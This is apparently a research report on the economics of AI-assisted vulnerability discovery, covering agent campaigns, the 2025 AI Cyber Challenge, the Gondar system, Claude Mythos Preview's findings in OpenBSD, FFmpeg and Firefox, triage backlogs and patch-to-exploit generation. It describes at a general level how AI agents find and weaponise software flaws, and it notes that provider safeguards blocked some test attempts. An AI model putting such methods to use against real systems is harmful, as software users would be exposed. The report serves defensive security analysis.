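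The bugs Grok found cost $165 each on average, but the last one cost about eight times as much. For GPT-6 Sol, bugs in the last third cost slightly less than average. These figures cover only tokens, not the test machines or the judge.

Under the exponential cost law, the third million should yield about 58 per cent as many bugs as the second, because going from two million to three is only 0.58 of a doubling. Grok should have found three or four bugs in the third million, but it found one. With only seven bugs across the two periods, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five. The DeepSeek numbers are just as inconclusive. Both models found bugs at a slower rate, and their data fit either α = 1 or a curve that is levelling off.

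No positive α fits GPT-6 Sol, because the formula requires each million tokens to yield fewer bugs than the last. Even at a constant rate, a jump from 22 to 43 bugs would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time if the bugs turned up independently. They probably didn't, because 99 of Sol's 116 bugs were in three drivers that read disk images, and an agent that has learned to build damaged images for one of these drivers may find several bugs in quick succession.

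Kim and colleagues ran only one campaign per model and component in this comparison, so the surge may not recur. But they repeated Sol's first two million tokens three times with each of three disassemblers. With Ghidra, the one used in the main comparison, Sol averaged 46 bugs in the first million tokens and 24 in the second. With IDA Pro it averaged 46 and 39, and with Binary Ninja 41 and 46. The agent's tools, as well as the model, thus seem to affect how quickly returns diminish over a run.

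Sol searched all 12 components 11 times, counting these repeats and two runs with fewer tools. On average, each run found 29 bugs that still crashed a Windows version released nine months later. Together the runs found 125 different bugs of this kind, so an average run found less than a quarter of them. At least 58 appeared in only one run, so by the reasoning Böhme applied to libjpeg-turbo, a twelfth run should find at least five new ones. Some of the variation between runs comes from the different tools, so the 11 runs don't give a clean estimate of α.

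Agents that read more code did not reliably find more bugs. Across the 84 campaigns of the main comparison, the number of bugs an agent found had almost no correlation with the number of functions it inspected (−0.04) and a weak correlation with the number of experiments it ran on the test machine (0.29). In 77 of 110 cases where a model found a bug that survived the nine months of updates, another model had inspected the same function by that stage of its own campaign and never reported a bug there. A fuzzer can likewise run a line of code without exposing a bug in it, but an agent has the further problem of recognising a bug in the code it reads.

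### Higher spending without better results

Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, examined 200 runs in which agents looked for known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Three of the four agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, inside different software. On the same ten tasks, OpenCode succeeded every time for a total of $8.58. EnIGMA and Cybench each succeeded five times, at total costs of $21.06 and $49.34 respectively.

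Failed runs account for some of the difference, because an agent that finds nothing can keep spending until the two-hour limit. Lu and Chen also suspect that EnIGMA and Cybench discard earlier history and then have to repeat analysis. Across all 200 runs, agents used 60 per cent of their tokens to find and understand code and to work out how to trigger a flaw. Lu and Chen ran each combination of agent, method and task once and did not vary the budget, so their results don't show how discoveries increase with spending. The results do show that total spending is a poor measure of search effort when some agents repeat more work than others.

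In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the budget when they tested agents on business-logic vulnerabilities, in which a program breaks its own rules about who may do what. In one example, a user could create an access token for an administrator, though users were supposed to create tokens only for their own accounts. With a limit of 20 minutes and $5, the best of six systems succeeded in 23 per cent of its attempts.

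The experimenters then took ten vulnerabilities that all six models had missed, added two stronger models and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. Of 160 planned attempts, the providers' safeguards blocked 21, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the remaining 139 succeeded, and seven of the ten vulnerabilities stayed unsolved. Five of the eight successes came within the old limits, so at most three needed the higher ones. Those five came from a second try or from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced four of the eight successes.

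This test cannot determine α because it has only two budget levels and a deliberately difficult set of tasks. It does suggest that longer attempts often continue in the wrong direction. In one longer attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18 testing the automation tool n8n and tried 10,000 identification numbers by brute force. It reached the time limit without working out which user should have been denied access to what.

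## Whether better AI lowers the price of every bug

A better method can find bugs that the old one would practically never reach on any budget. By 2025, automated systems could use LLMs as well as fuzzers, and DARPA tested seven such systems in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help.

### The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge

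The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in projects with a total of 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of these (86 per cent) and patched 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent of the planted ones.

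DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task". DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of a successful submission, which could be a proof that a vulnerability exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. One vulnerability could therefore count several times for each team. The teams together spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on LLMs. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different vulnerabilities they found, although that spending also covered patching and a lot of duplicated work.

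These results don't show how much cheaper discovery had become since the Cyber Grand Challenge, where machines attacked each other through small programs written for the contest. The 2025 contest used real code, and teams scored by proving and patching vulnerabilities. The figure of 54 out of 63 combines the results of seven teams, and the 2016 figures measure effort in core-hours, not dollars.

### Gondar against more processors

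The winner, Team Atlanta, searched Java programs with an early version of a system called Gondar. Many Java vulnerabilities occur where a program passes outside data to a sensitive operation, such as running a system command or opening a file. Researchers call such a place a sink. Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, describe how Gondar finds and attacks sinks:

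1. A code-analysis tool lists every possible sink, and automatic checks and an LLM discard the unpromising ones. In 22 test projects this cut 8,262 candidates to 383.
2. An LLM agent reads the code between the program's entry point and a sink, and writes inputs that should get there.
3. When an input reaches a sink, a second agent tries to turn it into a working attack.
4. All the while, a greybox fuzzer called Jazzer mutates the agents' inputs, including the failed ones, and hands over any input of its own that reaches a sink.

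One test program runs a command only if a web request contains a phrase with the same SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, as "breakin the law". Random mutation would almost never produce that phrase, but an agent can read it in the code. In another case, an agent wrote an archive file that almost worked as an attack, and the fuzzer, Jazzer, mutated it into one that did. The team found seven of the 54 vulnerabilities in its benchmark only by using the agents and the fuzzer together.

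Fleischer and colleagues compared Gondar with Jazzer on those 54 vulnerabilities. The costs are for the whole benchmark, at Amazon's prices for processors and the providers' prices for LLMs:

| System | Cost | Vulnerabilities exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours per target | $98 | 8 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours per target | $3,264 | 8 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | $182 | 27 |
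| Gondar with GLM-5 | $392 | 35 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,051 | 41 |

The larger Jazzer run used 33 times as many core-hours, or about five doublings, and exploited nothing new. According to Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, half of the targets reached 95 per cent of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

Gondar's costs also rise steeply. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GLM-5 adds eight vulnerabilities at about $26 each, and replacing GLM-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro adds six more at about $440 each. These steps compare different models, not longer searches with one model, so they don't form a discovery curve. They still show that a method can make dozens of bugs very cheap to find while others remain expensive.

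In Böhme and Falk's model, Gondar moves the S-curves of certain bugs far to the left and leaves others where they were. Gondar covers 12 types of vulnerability, and the user tells it which type to look for. The benchmark also favours Gondar somewhat, since 20 of the 54 vulnerabilities came from the contest Team Atlanta built it for.

### The case that AI makes all discoveries cheap

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic said the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities had "all dropped dramatically".

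The best evidence comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports the cost of running the model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, usually pointing each run at a different file. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) takes "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and calculates an average cost of at most $417 to $833 per finding. Findings near the thousandth run may have cost much more than this average.

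Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000. They exposed several bugs, including one that 16 years of fuzzing and human review had missed. FFmpeg numbers the sections of a video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no section". Ordinary videos have a handful of sections per frame, but a frame with 65,536 sections contains a real one numbered 65,535, which causes FFmpeg to write outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues thought this bug would be hard to exploit.

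They also compared models on about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects, with one run each. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, while the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 took control of none. The gain in severe results was therefore larger than extra runs of the older models would suggest, though the comparison doesn't include the cost per run.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, drew the most optimistic conclusion. Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150, according to a Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla argued that attackers had benefited from a gap between the bugs machines could find and those people could. An attacker could spend months of skilled work on a single bug that the defender's fuzzers would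 miss. *Firefox* (2026), from the news site LWN, quotes Mozilla as saying that closing this gap "erodes the attacker's long-term advantage by making all discoveries cheap". The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and told defenders they could "finally find them all".

If the defender's tool can find every kind of bug that a person can, an attacker gains less by switching to a different method. Mozilla had seen no category of bug that the model missed, but that doesn't mean any given run has a good chance of finding a particular bug within a category. The jump from 22 to 271 is also a poor measure of the model's effect because, as an LWN reader objected, Mozilla did not run both models on the same code under the same conditions.

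Xint, a brand of the security company Theori, sells AI-powered vulnerability discovery. In *The falling cost of a hack*, it tested seven publicly available models on one critical vulnerability in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The vulnerability was not in the models' training data. The best model of eight months earlier had used 25 hours and $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another found it in September for $4.24, in 13 minutes.

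The price fell tenfold in two months, but that is the price of finding a known bug. Xint chose a program it knew contained a critical vulnerability, and could stop counting the cost when a model found it. Someone searching for an unknown bug has to pay for all the runs that find nothing, in programs that may contain no bugs. Once defenders have used the September model on V8 and fixed what it finds for $4, the next bug will be one that it missed. Pesoli and colleagues also distinguish replaying known bugs from discovering new ones, and recommend reporting the cost of failed runs too.

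### Sparse and dense sampling

Cheap discovery helps defenders most if they can find nearly every bug. Timothée Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that AI makes this possible for the first time. Until recently, skilled labour was so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the world's software, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. Their independent samples seldom overlapped, so defenders missed most of the bugs that attackers found. Fuzzing didn't change this because it takes a lot of work to set up, and many important programs have little fuzzing coverage. LLM agents are easy to apply to almost any code, so defenders can move to dense sampling and find most of the bugs.

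The arithmetic is less comforting while both sides improve. If a program has N vulnerabilities, and the attacker finds a share a and the defender a share d independently, the attacker is left with N × a × (1 − d) after the defender's fixes. For an invented program with 1,000 vulnerabilities and equally good searchers:

| Share found by each side | Found by the attacker | Left after the defender's fixes |
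|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 48 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 188 |
| 95% | 950 | 48 |

The attacker ends up worse off than at the start only when both sides find more than 95 per cent of the bugs. Defenders can do better than this if they search first, or if the two searches are not independent. Chauvin expects two people who use the same model on the same code to find many of the same bugs, which favours the defender.

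Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He infers that no later model will find as many latent vulnerabilities, meaning old ones in software already in use, as Mythos Preview did. This also requires that Mythos Preview alone found more than the 20 to 30 per cent that remained. He thinks it did, because nobody had searched most of that code before and severe vulnerabilities are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines. He makes exceptions for some types, including timing errors and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

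Firefox provides one test of Chauvin's inference, because other models have searched it since. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released in October 2026, fixed 167 vulnerabilities that OpenAI's tools had helped to find. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The two counts may overlap. Neither reaches 271, so the inference holds so far for Firefox.

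His percentage looks high, however. If the 293 vulnerabilities found by the two Claude models were 70 to 80 per cent of the total, between 73 and 126 should have remained, but OpenAI's tools helped find at least 167. This check is rough because it leaves out what people and fuzzers had found, includes less severe bugs, and ignores code that Mozilla added after April.

The Linux kernel is a harder case for Chauvin. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports on a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili, who also worked on Mechanical Phish. He and his students at Arizona State University compared their results with the 479 kernel vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had reportedly found. They found about 300 with older GPT models. Giving three GPT models a more structured workflow raised the count to about 600, and training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000.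 Even if these included all 479, more than 500 were not among Mythos Preview's reported finds. The account is second-hand and omits the bugs' severity, and the team found them faster than it could report them. Still, the increase came from using old models better, which suggests that a single model's search can miss many of the bugs that exist.

The total number of recorded vulnerabilities has meanwhile risen fast. The main public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gained about 48,000 entries in 2025. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 93,450 new entries in 2026 by 9 November. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity entries from notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. In November, Schneier's *AI Vulnerability Finding*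 (2026) quoted an unsourced social media comment that 3 per cent of all critical bugs ever recorded had been discovered in the previous month.

These totals don't contradict Chauvin, because they mix code that defenders have searched before with code they are searching for the first time. Anthropic alone had reported vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by May and in 680 by November. Each new project has its own supply of easy bugs. A defender who can choose among thousands of unexamined programs may therefore find the next bug cheaply, even as the next bug in Firefox or OpenBSD becomes more expensive. Brumley's 28-cent bugs in Debian also came from a wide, shallow search.

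### The cost of triage and repair

Pesoli and colleagues use the term "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing vulnerabilities. They argue that as AI makes candidate reports cheap, scarcity moves to the people who check and repair them. In their model, the cost of one confirmed vulnerability is

(C_G + C_V) / (N × π)

where C_G is the cost of generating N reports, C_V is the cost of checking them, and π is the share that turn out to be vulnerabilities. Proving the impact of a vulnerability, preparing a fix, and getting it reviewed and released cost extra.

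They apply this to the earlier Firefox search with Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. All described real bugs, but only 22 were vulnerabilities. If an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking costs between $255 and $2,545 per vulnerability. The hours and rates are assumptions, but under them a confirmed vulnerability would cost at least $255 even if the model generated reports for free.

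Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source work on a dashboard and says human triage is the step that limits the pace. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May totals for reports and patches, and VulnCheck gives the number of candidates at that time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
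| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic added 28 candidates for every additional patch. At the period's pace of about three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. The pace may increase, since patches lag behind reports, and maintainers will decide not to fix some of the bugs.

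External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2 per cent of them real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. It excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, points to the file-transfer tool curl. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated six as low in severity. Nine were still undecided.

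VulnCheck also counts only 217 fixes, but that figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists about a fifth of the candidates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's data and found it only partly justified. It notes that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

AI can also reduce the cost of triage. Chauvin argues that a proof of a bug that a maintainer can run shows the bug's impact without a long investigation, and that companies are starting to ask for such proofs instead of long reports. All 112 Firefox reports described real bugs because a tool that detects illegal memory access had confirmed each crash. A proof can also keep experts from dismissing a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed one in the operating system FreeBSD, because a standard defence normally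 blocks attacks of that type, but Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit because the defence didn't cover that piece of code.

AI models are also getting better at proving that a bug can be exploited. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. But a crash detector can't confirm a logic bug, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in, so someone still has to decide what the program was meant to do.

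Even after a bug is proven, someone has to fix it. Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects sends maintainers proposed fixes with its reports, according to Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, but maintainers still have to check that a fix breaks nothing else and then release it. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a passage from Anthropic's update on longform.social. They may soon have less time. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for severe vulnerabilities in January 2027.

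Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the bug was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a malicious web page in Firefox.
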